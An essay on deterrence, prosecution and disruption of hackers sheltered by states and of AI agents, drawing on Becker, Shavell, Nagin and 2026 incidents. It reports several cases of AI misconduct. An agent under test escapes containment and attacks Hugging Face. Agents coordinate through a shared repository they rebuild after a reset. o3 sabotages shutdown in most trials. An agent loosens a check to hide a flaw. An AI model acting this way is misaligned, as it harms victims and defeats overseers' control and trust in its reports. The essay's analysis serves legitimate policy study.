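# Governing Harmful Actors That Deterrence and Prosecution Cannot Reach: Cybercriminals and AI Agents

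## What is deterrence, and which offenders does it fail to reach?

Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect a penalty that outweighs the gain. Criminal law relies on it heavily, threatening people with prison if they commit crimes such as burglary or fraud. Civil law does something similar with money, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful. Both kinds of deterrence require an offender whom the authorities can find and who has something to lose.

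Some offenders do not fit that description. Hackers who attack foreign companies from a safe haven, a country that will neither prosecute them for attacks abroad nor hand them over, run almost no risk of arrest. An AI agent is an AI model that is given tools and a task and acts on computers without a person approving each action. If it breaks into a network, it has no liberty or savings for a court to take away. Computer security specialists have long dealt with hackers in safe havens and have developed controls that do not depend on arrest. Whether those controls would also work on a harmful AI agent depends on why they work against hackers.

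### The standard model

The economist Gary Becker gave the modern theory its form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first printed in 1968, assumed that a person offends when the expected utility of the offence exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and face different benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U turns money into utility. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, U is simply money and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Set the value of the honest alternative to zero, write G for the gain and S for the cost of the sanction as the offender values it, and the rule is that the actor offends when

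G > p × S.

Suppose a hacker stands to gain $100,000 from an attack, would give up $1 million to avoid a five-year prison term, and has a 1 in 500 chance of serving it. The expected cost of punishment is $1 million divided by 500, or $2,000. If the legislature doubles the sentence and the hacker dreads the new term exactly twice as much, the expected cost rises to $4,000, and the attack still goes ahead. To stop it through severity alone, S would have to reach $50 million, which would mean a 250-year term. To stop it through probability alone, p would have to rise to 1 in 10, which would be difficult but conceivable for a police force to achieve.

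Doubling either p or S gives $4,000, so the model in this form offers no reason to prefer certain punishment to severe punishment. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought probability mattered more, but that none of the prominent theories of crime helped explain why. The support for their view comes from data.

### Why certainty counts for more than severity

*Deterrence*, one of several reviews of that data by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, picks out a handful of studies that separate the threat of prison from other influences on crime rates. They offer little support for long sentences. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20 percent lower than those of a comparable group with one such conviction. The law did deter crime, but the added prison time probably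 far outweighed the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme that moved gun cases to federal courts with much longer sentences had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending hardly changed at age 18, when young people move into the much harsher adult courts.

Nagin concluded from evidence on policing that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than anything that happens afterwards in court. For example, when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply at once. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, the police roughly doubled patrols at some of the city's highest-crime addresses, and crime calls there fell by between 6 and 13 percent relative to addresses without the extra patrols.

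There are a few plausible reasons why the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of punishment. Arrest alone can lose a person their job and the respect of friends and family, however mild the sentence. Adding years to an already long sentence seems to deter little more. And offenders often do not know the penalties, as the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) points out, so they may not notice when a new law raises them. Deterrence depends on the risk offenders perceive. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) also gives perceived certainty the largest role, but warns that deterrence is an expensive way to obtain small gains in compliance.

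In Nagin's review, the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities: that the police identify and catch the offender, that a prosecutor brings the case, that a court convicts and that a sentence follows. This matters for hackers and agents because one very small factor makes the whole product small. In the invented hacker's case, suppose investigators can name the attacker half the time, but only 1 named attacker in 250 is ever tried and jailed, which gives the 1 in 500 chance of punishment. Identifying every attacker would double that chance to 1 in 250 but would not change the hacker's choice.

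A randomised trial on unpaid court fines also found that the threat of imminent and nearly certain jail time, even a short spell, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin takes this to mean that certainty has to lead to something unpleasant, though not necessarily draconian. Even the certainty of being caught therefore does not deter an actor that would face no consequences.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary crime, mostly on the street. When Denmark's police were gone, fraud, which visible patrols do much less to prevent, rose less than robbery. Hackers don't encounter street patrols, so the Minneapolis percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for computer crime, though the arithmetic applies well enough.

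### Three ways for the threat to fail

Deterrence fails to reach the sheltered hacker because p, the probability of punishment, is low. The hacker may fear prison as much as anyone, but has little reason to expect it.

For an AI agent the trouble lies in S. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that an agent has no career or professional standing to protect and that prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain the model, restrict its tools or end the process, and those are useful interventions. But they change a piece of software after the event, whereas a threat of punishment works on a person beforehand, through that person's stake in the future. (Whether someone could train an agent to respond to penalties is a separate matter; current systems mostly lack lasting preferences about their own fate.)

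The remaining failure concerns defendants who care about the sanction and are easy for a court to find, but cannot pay it. Lawyers call them judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because $30,000 is all they can lose. Likewise, a power company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. In the inequality, S stops growing once it reaches the value of what the actor owns.

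Writers on the economics of liability long treated the last problem and the problem of defendants who are never found as one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that the two should be kept separate, and a few more invented numbers suggest why. In this example, three offenders each gain $100,000. The first is the hacker from before. The second is an AI agent with an even chance of being detected and given a "punishment" that leaves it no worse off. The third is a company that has paid its $100,000 profit out to its owners and kept $40,000 itself, and it has an even chance of losing a lawsuit for $1 million.

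| Offender | Expected cost at present | If punishment were certain | If the penalty on paper were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered hacker | $2,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| AI agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Judgment-proof company | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Only one figure in the table exceeds the gain, the one for a hacker who is certain to be punished. Deterring the hacker therefore requires a better chance of arrest, and where a foreign government blocks arrest, a longer sentence is no substitute. The company would need to have more to lose. The remedies Shavell lists include compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets for anyone entering a risky business, liability for owners or employers, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties, since a person with no money may still fear prison. The agent's figures are the same across its row, so stopping it requires either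 limiting what it can do or directing the threat of punishment at somebody else.

### Making the offence impossible

Prison is the oldest way to limit what an offender can do. Besides deterring people through fear, it incapacitates them, since a burglar in a cell cannot burgle houses. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) compares the two effects in a model where people live for two periods and may commit a crime in each. In one worked case, a crime brings the offender 10 and does harm of 100, while each period in prison reduces the prisoner's well-being by 20 and costs the state 5. Deterring everyone requires a probability of capture of at least 0.5. If the probability is below 0.2, even a life sentence of two periods deters no one.

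Each capture of a young offender still saves society 40, before the cost of policing, because holding the offender for both periods costs 2 × (20 + 5) = 50 and prevents a later crime with a net harm of 100 − 10 = 90. That saving does not depend on p. Deterrence has a threshold below which a threat achieves nothing, while incapacitation yields some benefit with every offender caught. Shavell concludes that it can be sensible to incapacitate people whom a bigger police budget could have deterred, because the bigger budget costs too much.

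Prison works poorly against these offenders, though, because they must first be caught. At a catch rate of 1 in 500, it would hold very few hackers. Shavell also cites an older objection from the economist Isaac Ehrlich that new thieves may replace the jailed ones if there is a market for stolen cars. When offenders are out of reach, incapacitation has to work on their tools and targets.

One form of this is hardening, which means changing the target so that an attack fails or does less damage, whoever attempts it. Another is the takedown, in which someone seizes or disables the servers, domains or accounts that an offender uses. Criminologists would class both as situational crime prevention, an approach developed mainly by Ronald Clarke that reduces opportunities for crime, largely without trying to change offenders' character. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) gives road humps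 to stop speeding as an everyday example. It also reports the standard complaint that such measures merely suppress an impulse which will break out on some other occasion. Criminologists now use the term displacement for an offence moving to another target, method or supplier. Displacement is a serious worry, but it is not inevitable. The evaluations of concentrated police patrols that Nagin reviews found no material shift of crime to the surrounding streets, and some found that crime fell there too.

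The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Understanding situational crime prevention* describes situational measures as raising the risks and difficulties of crime and reducing its rewards. Added risk affects only offenders who care about it, while added difficulty may either persuade offenders to give up or make their attempts fail. The results of a single control can therefore combine deterrence, where offenders choose not to offend, with incapacitation, where they are unable to.

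Website takedowns can both deter offenders and directly prevent crime. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who remove criminal websites or handle requests to remove them. One police participant recalled that after a prominent arrest and takedown, the owners of similar sites voluntarily took them offline. This deterrent effect would not extend to an actor without fear. But a takedown also stops visitors from reaching a fraudulent page, which prevents the page from stealing their passwords whether or not its author is afraid.

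A clear everyday example from drink-driving is the alcohol ignition interlock, a breath tester that prevents a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Two meta-analyses cited in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* found that repeat offending fell by about 64 percent while the device was on the vehicle. With one exception, evaluations found that the benefit ended when the device was removed. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* adds that the risk then returns to that of offenders who never had an interlock. Drivers whom the device had often locked out were also more likely to reoffend later.

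This looks like incapacitation. If the interlock had taught people to fear the consequences of drinking and driving, some of the improvement should have lasted after it was removed. Some deterrence may still be involved, because a driver might worry about who sees the record of lockouts. But preventing the car from starting would work even on a driver who feared nothing, so the same kind of control could work on an AI agent. The control has to stay in place because it does not change the driver.

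### The people behind the agent

Comparing AI agents to hackers has a weakness, because somebody builds an agent and somebody sets it going. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and releases it. The deployer (some writers say "operator") is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work. One company can be both. In July 2026, as DeBardeleben recounts, an agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed.

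The people who make such decisions have jobs, assets and liberty to lose, so the ordinary inequality applies to them. Holding another party liable for an injurer's harm is an old remedy, and Shavell (1986) states that it reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Many developers and deployers clearly have assets at stake, but their control is less certain when software picks its own steps. DeBardeleben adds that liability affects the agent only through the organisation's choices about its deployment, so the threat of liability stops a harmful action at the moment the agent selects it only if that threat has already produced working restrictions.

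An agent with a solvent, identifiable deployer may therefore be easier to govern than a hacker in a safe haven. Governing the agent is harder when its deployer is also in a safe haven, has no money, or cannot be identified. The agent does not respond to the threat of punishment, and such a deployer, who might respond, has little reason to expect punishment.

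## How far can prosecution reach hackers whom a state shelters?

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can sell the victim the key. Suppose a gang in Russia uses it on a hospital in Ohio. To put a gang member in prison, American authorities have to find out who did it, collect evidence a court will accept, get the suspect into custody and win at trial. The case can fail at any step, and it often fails at custody even when the investigation has gone well.

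### Where a case stalls

Identifying the attacker is hard but far from hopeless. *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024) describes criminals who rent servers from third parties, hide their location with anonymising tools and move money through go-betweens. People whose computers have been hijacked for an attack often don't know it. But gangs quarrel and make mistakes, and leaked chat logs have exposed how several of them operate.

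The evidence tends to be scattered over several countries. Police who want records from a hosting company in another country normally have to go through that country's government, under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Wilde and Landi found that even where such a treaty exists, cases face delays of months or years, and an arrest is far from guaranteed.

The hacker must then be arrested, but American police have no power to make arrests on foreign soil, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its own citizens, or surrendering them to another country for trial. A Russian court could try the hacker instead, but that depends on whether the Russian state wants a trial.

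A state that shelters hackers sometimes wants some of them arrested. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats, describes Russia as a selective safe haven. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the servers and funds of Cryptex and UAPS, two services that laundered money for criminals. About a week later, Russian investigators announced their own inquiry and nearly 100 arrests.

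Leading ransomware criminals have mostly fared better than launderers. German police had four alleged members of Trickbot, the gang behind the Conti ransomware, added to the EU's most-wanted list, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them by late 2025. Russian media did report the arrest of another Trickbot member in 2024. German authorities say that one of the four, Vitalii Kovalev, led Conti, and in leaked chats another criminal linked him to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Much of the evidence for such ties is gossip between criminals, but the difference in treatment between launderers and ransomware leaders is visible without the chats.

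### How few cybercrimes lead to an arrest

The best-known estimate is that about 3 in every 1,000 reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), published by the Washington think tank Third Way. The report counts 581 hacking arrests by state and local police in 2016 and 251 cybercrime arrests by the Secret Service. It has no 2016 figure for the FBI, so it adds an allowance based on the FBI's 105 arrests in 2014 and 49 in 2015, which brings the total to at most 927. That is 0.31 percent of the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the rate falls to about 0.05 percent.

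The arrests and complaints in that fraction don't match well, because the arrests are mainly for hacking and the complaints cover many kinds of internet crime. Eoyang and colleagues judged that at most 193,700 of the complaints described serious attempts at a breach, and dividing by that number instead gives 0.48 percent. The local arrest figures also came from only 6,849 agencies, well under half of those in the country. Third Way conceded in *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* that the data were incomplete.

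A bigger problem is that the estimate gives arrests per incident, not an offender's chance of being caught. A hacker who attacks 100 victims in a year, with a 0.05 percent risk of arrest each time, has roughly a 5 percent chance of arrest over the year. For the same reason, Eoyang and colleagues overstate the contrast with property crime (18 percent of cases cleared) and violent crime (46 percent). One arrest can clear a dozen burglaries, but an arrest for a dozen hacks counts only once in their cybercrime figure.

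However, arrests do not always lead to convictions. In 2016, the FBI obtained only nine convictions from cases it had developed out of those complaints.

More recent figures from Germany show a much higher success rate, but it leaves out crimes committed from abroad. Police there recorded 131,391 cybercrimes committed from within the country in 2024 and solved just under a third, according to *Crime statistics*, a report by the German technology news site Heise. Another 201,877 came from abroad. The federal police count these separately, and the Bundeskriminalamt's *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime* explains that the count includes offences where the suspect's location is unknown. If police had solved none of the cases from abroad, the overall rate would be about 13 percent.

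The German figure can't be compared with the American one because German police count a case as solved once they have identified a suspect, and many of the cases are ordinary frauds using someone else's payment details.

The share of cases solved is also falling in at least some places. In Saxony, it fell from 54.8 percent in 2021 to 35.7 percent in 2025, according to the Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*. Recorded cases rose by about a third over those years, while the number solved fell from 1,822 to 1,575. Austria's Bundeskriminalamt likewise reported more cases and a slightly lower share solved for 2025.

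These numbers cover both offenders whom the police can easily reach and those in safe havens, so the risk to a sheltered hacker must be below the average. The 1 in 500 chance of prison assumed for the invented hacker in the previous section is therefore probably too high for a single attack.

### Travellers, REvil and the 2024 exchange

Prosecutors can sometimes reach sheltered hackers who choose to travel abroad. Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, ran large online markets for stolen payment card data. US prosecutors showed that contacts in the FSB, Russia's security service, had helped him evade the law for years. In 2014 Secret Service agents caught him on holiday in the Maldives, which Eastern European cybercriminals then regarded as safe, and a US court later sentenced him to 27 years in prison (Krebs on Security, 2024).

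Klyushin owned a Moscow technology company that worked for the Russian government. His group stole information from companies and used it to trade shares, in a scheme that prosecutors valued at $93 million. He was arrested in Switzerland on his way to a ski resort and was sentenced to nine years in prison in September 2023. Four alleged accomplices remained at large, including Ivan Ermakov, whom the United States had already charged in 2018 with hacking Democratic Party email accounts.

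On 1 August 2024, both convicted men went home in an exchange of 24 prisoners between Russia and Western countries. Seleznev had spent about ten years in custody, and Klyushin left less than a year after his sentencing. An offender whom the Kremlin wants back can expect to serve less time than the judge orders, which lowers S in the inequality as well as p. Two cases are too few to estimate how much less. Still, prison kept Seleznev out of the card trade during those years.

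In 2021 the ransomware gang REvil attacked thousands of companies through the software supplier Kaseya. President Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against such groups, and in January 2022 Russian police detained 14 suspected REvil members in Russia, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

Only eight of the 14 reached court, and the charges concerned stolen payment cards rather than ransomware. A court sentenced four of them in October 2024 to terms of at least four and a half years, as SecurityWeek reported. The other four received five years in June 2025 and walked free immediately, because the judge counted the time they had spent awaiting trial. The court also took two BMWs and more than $1.1 million in cash from one of them, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). (The Record belongs to Recorded Future.)

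These men spent more than three years in custody, so the Russian state can find and hold its hackers when it chooses. It arrested them when it had something to discuss with Washington. The arrests also did not end REvil, which had already shut down in 2021.

### The Binance theft

Prosecutors have even less chance of reaching North Korea's hackers, because the hackers work for the state that would have to arrest them. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital currency within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI tied the theft to TraderTraitor, a group it also blames for taking about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

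The United States has been charging North Korean hackers for years. *Guidance on the North Korean Cyber Threat*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists a September 2018 criminal complaint against a programmer backed by the regime. The Justice Department later announced an indictment charging the same programmer and two others over a series of thefts and extortion schemes. The bank heists alone targeted more than $1.2 billion.

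The thefts kept growing. According to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026, and the average loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Nobody knows what would have happened without the charges, but they probably didn't deter much.

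Pursuing the money worked better. The Secret Service and cryptocurrency companies began freezing funds within minutes of the theft. By 23 November, the government had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, a little under half of the total, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Prosecutors sought forfeiture of $1.1 billion that day, which they can do while the thieves are in Pyongyang as long as the assets are within reach.

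The blockchain security firm Elliptic found that the launderers moved the rest through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Its co-founder thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision and probably not the work of an AI agent.

It is also unclear who loses money when funds are frozen. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor passes stolen money almost immediately to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers carry the risk from then on. If he is right, the freeze may have cost North Korea less than $2.9 billion this time. But launderers who lose money on one theft will presumably pay less for the next.

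### Is it worth charging people who will never stand trial?

Defenders of these indictments argue that they put on record who carried out an attack, with enough detail to persuade allies and support sanctions. That record is useful, but a government can name an attacker without charging anyone. The FBI named North Korea for the Binance theft in a short alert that listed cryptocurrency addresses for companies to block. An indictment usually gives more detail, but nobody tests it in cross-examination if the defendant never appears.

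The argument about travel is better. A wanted hacker who stays in Russia is safe, but gives up ski trips to Switzerland. Suppose the hypothetical hacker from the previous section, whom investigators can name half the time, would pay $60,000 to keep the freedom to travel. The risk of being named then has an expected cost of $30,000, compared with $2,000 for the remote prospect of prison. That would not outweigh a gain of $100,000, but it might deter a less profitable crime.

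A hacker who is already on a wanted list has no more travel to lose, so the threat of losing it cannot deter an attack on another hospital. Publishing an indictment also warns its target to stay at home, so prosecutors who hope to catch someone at an airport do better to keep the charges sealed. The travel restriction may also be looser than it sounds, since a researcher cited by Recorded Future believes that Conti members flew privately to Dubai with a Russian member of parliament.

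Naming suspects may also damage trust among criminals. The Bundeskriminalamt, Germany's federal police, names them to ruin their reputation with other offenders, according to Heise's *BKA cybercrime situation*. Recorded Future found signs that some of this works in the aftermath of Operation Endgame, a European campaign that began in May 2024 and combined server seizures with mocking videos and wanted notices. Ransomware groups vetted recruits more strictly and moved to closed channels, and members complained of scams and impersonators.

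That evidence comes from forums and leaked chats, where complaints are common. It doesn't separate the effect of naming from the effects of the seizures and the Russian arrests, which happened over the same period. But stricter vetting slows a gang down and makes it more expensive to run, so naming could reduce crime somewhat even if no gang member comes to fear prison.

Critics reply that this amounts to very little. A 2026 commentary from CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, observes that the penalties for hacking have been negligible for decades, which leaves foreign states little incentive to stop. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, praised Endgame's creativity but thought it unlikely that many offenders would face justice while Russia remained a safe haven. Some critics also argue that charging people whom the government can't arrest shows weakness and may embolden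 them. This is difficult to test, because the growth of North Korean theft after 2018 is consistent with that claim but equally consistent with the charges making no difference while the targets became richer.

The evidence so far suggests the critics are mostly right that charges do little against hackers who work for a state or gang leaders with good political connections. Charges do more against profit-seeking criminals who want to travel, or who depend on partners that could desert them. Eoyang and colleagues wanted the United States to shift effort from defence towards catching human attackers. That should raise the risk for these criminals, but more investigators would not persuade Russia or North Korea to hand over the hackers they shelter.

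### From arrest to disruption

Western police increasingly disrupt hackers' operations without waiting for arrests. Wilde and Landi conclude that disruption appears to have become their primary objective, even if police would still like to see offenders in court. Police hack into criminals' servers to take them down, and sometimes delete malware from victims' computers. German police have used this approach several times a year since 2023. Gangs often rebuild, but the interruption spares some victims and doesn't require extraditing anyone.

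American court rules used to let judges authorise searches only of devices in their own districts, with few exceptions. This hindered investigations because police often don't know where a hacker's computer is. In 2015 the FBI took over a server in North Carolina that hosted a child abuse site, kept the site running for two weeks and installed software on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors to identify them. Some defendants successfully argued that the warrant did not cover devices outside the judge's district.

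In 2016 the Justice Department secured a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A single warrant can now cover any number of devices if technical means conceal their location or if victims are in five or more districts. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands expanded police hacking powers between 2016 and 2019.

One objection is that when police delete malware from an infected computer without telling its owner, they enter and alter the property of someone they do not suspect of anything. In a later RUSI commentary, *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, Wilde and Landi note that outsiders may have had no chance to check the tools. Police who buy software flaws for such work may also feed the market that criminals use. A warrant gives some protection against abuse, but the owner cannot contest it beforehand.

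Sovereignty is a harder problem. If a hacker has hidden a server's location, police cannot know which country it is in before they break in, so they cannot ask that country for permission. States broadly agree that such intrusions can violate sovereignty but often have good justifications. A friendly government will probably forgive police who knock a server offline by mistake, but Russia or China might treat the same act as a military attack.

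The American powers are also legally shaky because they depend heavily on a procedural rule that defendants could challenge. In Britain, a statute expressly authorises and limits what police may do. Congress could fix this problem with its own statute, but it could not give the FBI authority over a server in another country.

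## Can an AI agent be deterred by punishment?

Sheltered hackers might well be deterred if anyone could arrest them, but it is unclear whether a threat can influence an AI agent at all.

Current AI agents react to penalties, but unreliably, and mostly when the penalty interferes with a goal someone has given them. In one set of experiments, blocking agents worked much better than punishing them, although the design guaranteed part of that result.

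### What a threat needs from its target

According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. Two further conditions, which a human offender meets automatically, are that the adversary lasts long enough to suffer the penalty and that the authorities can tell it apart from others.

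Current agents do best on foresight. An agent that plans has to predict what its actions will lead to, and a language model can read a rule and its penalty. But a law passed after the model's training has no influence on an agent unless someone puts it in the agent's instructions or the agent looks it up.

Caring about the penalty is harder. "Caring" here means only that the prospect of the penalty changes what the agent does, with or without any feeling. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent may correctly predict that loosening a numerical check will hide a flaw, and loosen it anyway because the task rewards a finished run. Better prediction does not give the agent a future of its own to protect.

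Many agents also run only briefly. A call to a language model is often stateless, so nothing carries over to the next call unless developers build a memory around the model. If an agent breaks into a server, its process may have ended by the time a court orders a penalty, and a new copy of the model with new instructions would have no record of the break-in.

Yet a plan can outlast the agents that made it. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, agents used a shared software repository as a message board, and they rebuilt the board four days after a reset, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that year's incidents. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, all of them drawn from one internal research model. It isn't obvious whether a penalty should fall on the 700, on all 1,200 or on the model.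 (Tracing an agent to the person who deployed it is a separate technical problem.)

### The case that threats cannot work

Unlike a person, an AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, a difference DeBardeleben calls "accountability asymmetry". When an agent does harm, the people and institutions responsible for it bear the consequences, not the component that chose the action. DeBardeleben doesn't assume that people behave better than machines and takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious.

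Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a similar view from 18 incidents in 2026. Classical deterrence requires an offender who anticipates a sanction, and they found no such offender in the record. The consequences fell on developers, their partners and the victims. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the record doesn't show anybody threatening these agents with a penalty. It shows that agents, like people, misbehave when there is no threat of punishment.

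DeBardeleben accepts that future AI agents might develop a lasting interest in staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, and that penalties might then work. But deliberately giving an agent such an interest could be dangerous, because it might resist being shut down or conceal its defects to keep its authority. For deterrence to help, people would have to impose sanctions reliably without giving the agent new reasons to escape their control.

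Some evidence supports this worry. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes Palisade Research's tests of whether models would let a computer shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The researchers then told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often, though some other changes of wording increased resistance more.

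A deterrent threat roughly amounts to telling a model that it has more to lose. These were short tests on models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but the effect is in the direction DeBardeleben fears.

Human offenders also hide evidence and run from the police, but people don't usually treat this as a reason to abandon criminal penalties. A milder penalty, such as a smaller budget, would give an agent less reason to resist shutdown than a threat of deletion would, but it would still give the agent a reason to hide what it had done. That risk is more acceptable when people can monitor the agent closely, though they then have less need of a deterrent.

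### The case for penalising agents directly

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think that penalties can work on agents and that the law will need such penalties. They also want people to be held responsible for their agents, but those people may be out of the country, dead or unable to pay. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) adds that an agent may keep running after the person who launched it has abandoned it or lost control, so there may be no owner left for the threat of liability to deter.

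Even a careful, solvent owner can't check everything an AI agent does. Arbel and colleagues imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company should pay if it encouraged the killings or could easily have prevented them. But often the company could not have known about the plan, while the employee knew and could easily have dropped it. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing them all would remove the benefit of having an agent.

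They expect penalties to work because agents already adapt to obstacles. An agent looks for another tool if one is missing, and moves its work elsewhere if a computer is slow. A fine or a seizure of assets is another obstacle. If the penalty sets back the agent's goal by more than the offence advances it, a competent agent will refrain. The agent does not need fear or consciousness for this, since even bacteria move towards food and away from poison.

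In Becker's inequality, this means measuring the gain G and the sanction S by their effect on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent's task is to make money by trading. If insider trading would bring in $1,000 but would certainly lead to a $5,000 fine on the trading account, the fine should deter it. The same fine would not deter an agent whose task is to delete a rival's files by midnight, unless it needed the money to delete them.

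The weak point in Arbel and colleagues' argument is that an agent adaptable enough to work around a missing tool may also find a way to evade an investigator. Their argument requires the sanction to be harder to avoid than the offence.

Punishment also has to fall on the right target. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not stop Betty. If each twin is content so long as one of them succeeds, the law would have to punish both. Punishing only one would achieve nothing, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes.

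One copy of an AI model may treat another copy's success as its own, or it may have a task that only it can complete. Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish "thin" identity, which links an agent's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a stable unit with one set of goals. Only thick identity allows the law to aim a penalty at an agent.

### A company for agents to run

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to be listed in a public registry. An agent could act for the A-corp only by presenting a digital key, which the bank or supplier it was dealing with would check against the registry.

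Suppose an A-corp's managing agent starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home network. It might allow one copy to read the network settings and another to spend up to $100. Every action that carries a valid key counts as the company's, even if a stray copy took it, so nobody has to decide whether there is one agent or 17.

This gives the law a defendant, but not necessarily one with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues rely on financial incentives to make its goals coherent. An agent needs funds and computing power whatever its goal is, and court-awarded damages would reduce both. The managing agent therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to agents that share its goal. Some managers will choose badly, and their companies will waste their assets and fail. The surviving companies should behave much like single agents that try to avoid lawsuits.

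This ingeniously avoids the philosophical question, but it suits some agents much better than others. An A-corp that trades goods and depends on its reputation would have a lot to lose. One with $500 in its account is judgment-proof, like Shavell's defendant with $30,000. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so owners would normally lose no more than their stake. But they expect courts to hold owners liable when a company has too little capital, and they are open to stricter liability if experience shows it is needed.

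Arbel and colleagues would also eventually make registration compulsory and require businesses to check an agent's credentials. Honest deployers would probably comply, but criminals would not. The scheme also depends on rationing computing power, which an agent that can break into computers may be able to steal. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used credentials they had found exposed online. Competition between A-corps would also take many rounds to weed out reckless ones, so it would not help if the first serious mistake were a catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues list this among the objections their proposal has to meet.

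### The older argument about electronic persons

Lawyers debated whether a machine could be a defendant well before language models became agents. Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that a court could in principle convict an AI system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch found the idea of convicting an AI system coherent in 2019, since the law already punishes corporations, which also have no feelings, but they concluded that modest changes to people's liability would be better.

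Jack Balkin had given the main reply in 2015, arguing that the law does not treat AI systems as bearers of rights or responsibilities, so its real task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. Ryan Calo thought that pretending the robots of the time had anything like intent did more harm than good. In 2025, Maarten Herbosch raised a version of the objection, arguing that agents were still too limited and too dependent on human consultation for personhood to have much appeal. Arbel and colleagues answer that this already looks dated, because agents now complete long tasks alone.

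That answer deals with Herbosch but only partly with Balkin. An agent's independence shows that it makes decisions, but making it the defendant is useful only if a penalty would change those decisions.

Lynn LoPucki raised a more practical objection in 2018, arguing that the law should ban businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. Such businesses might also register wherever regulation was weakest, as hackers settle in safe havens. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny unregistered agents access to American customers and to computing power. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by a computer protocol, so an A-corp would not be a major change in company law.

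### A simulated town with a repeat offender

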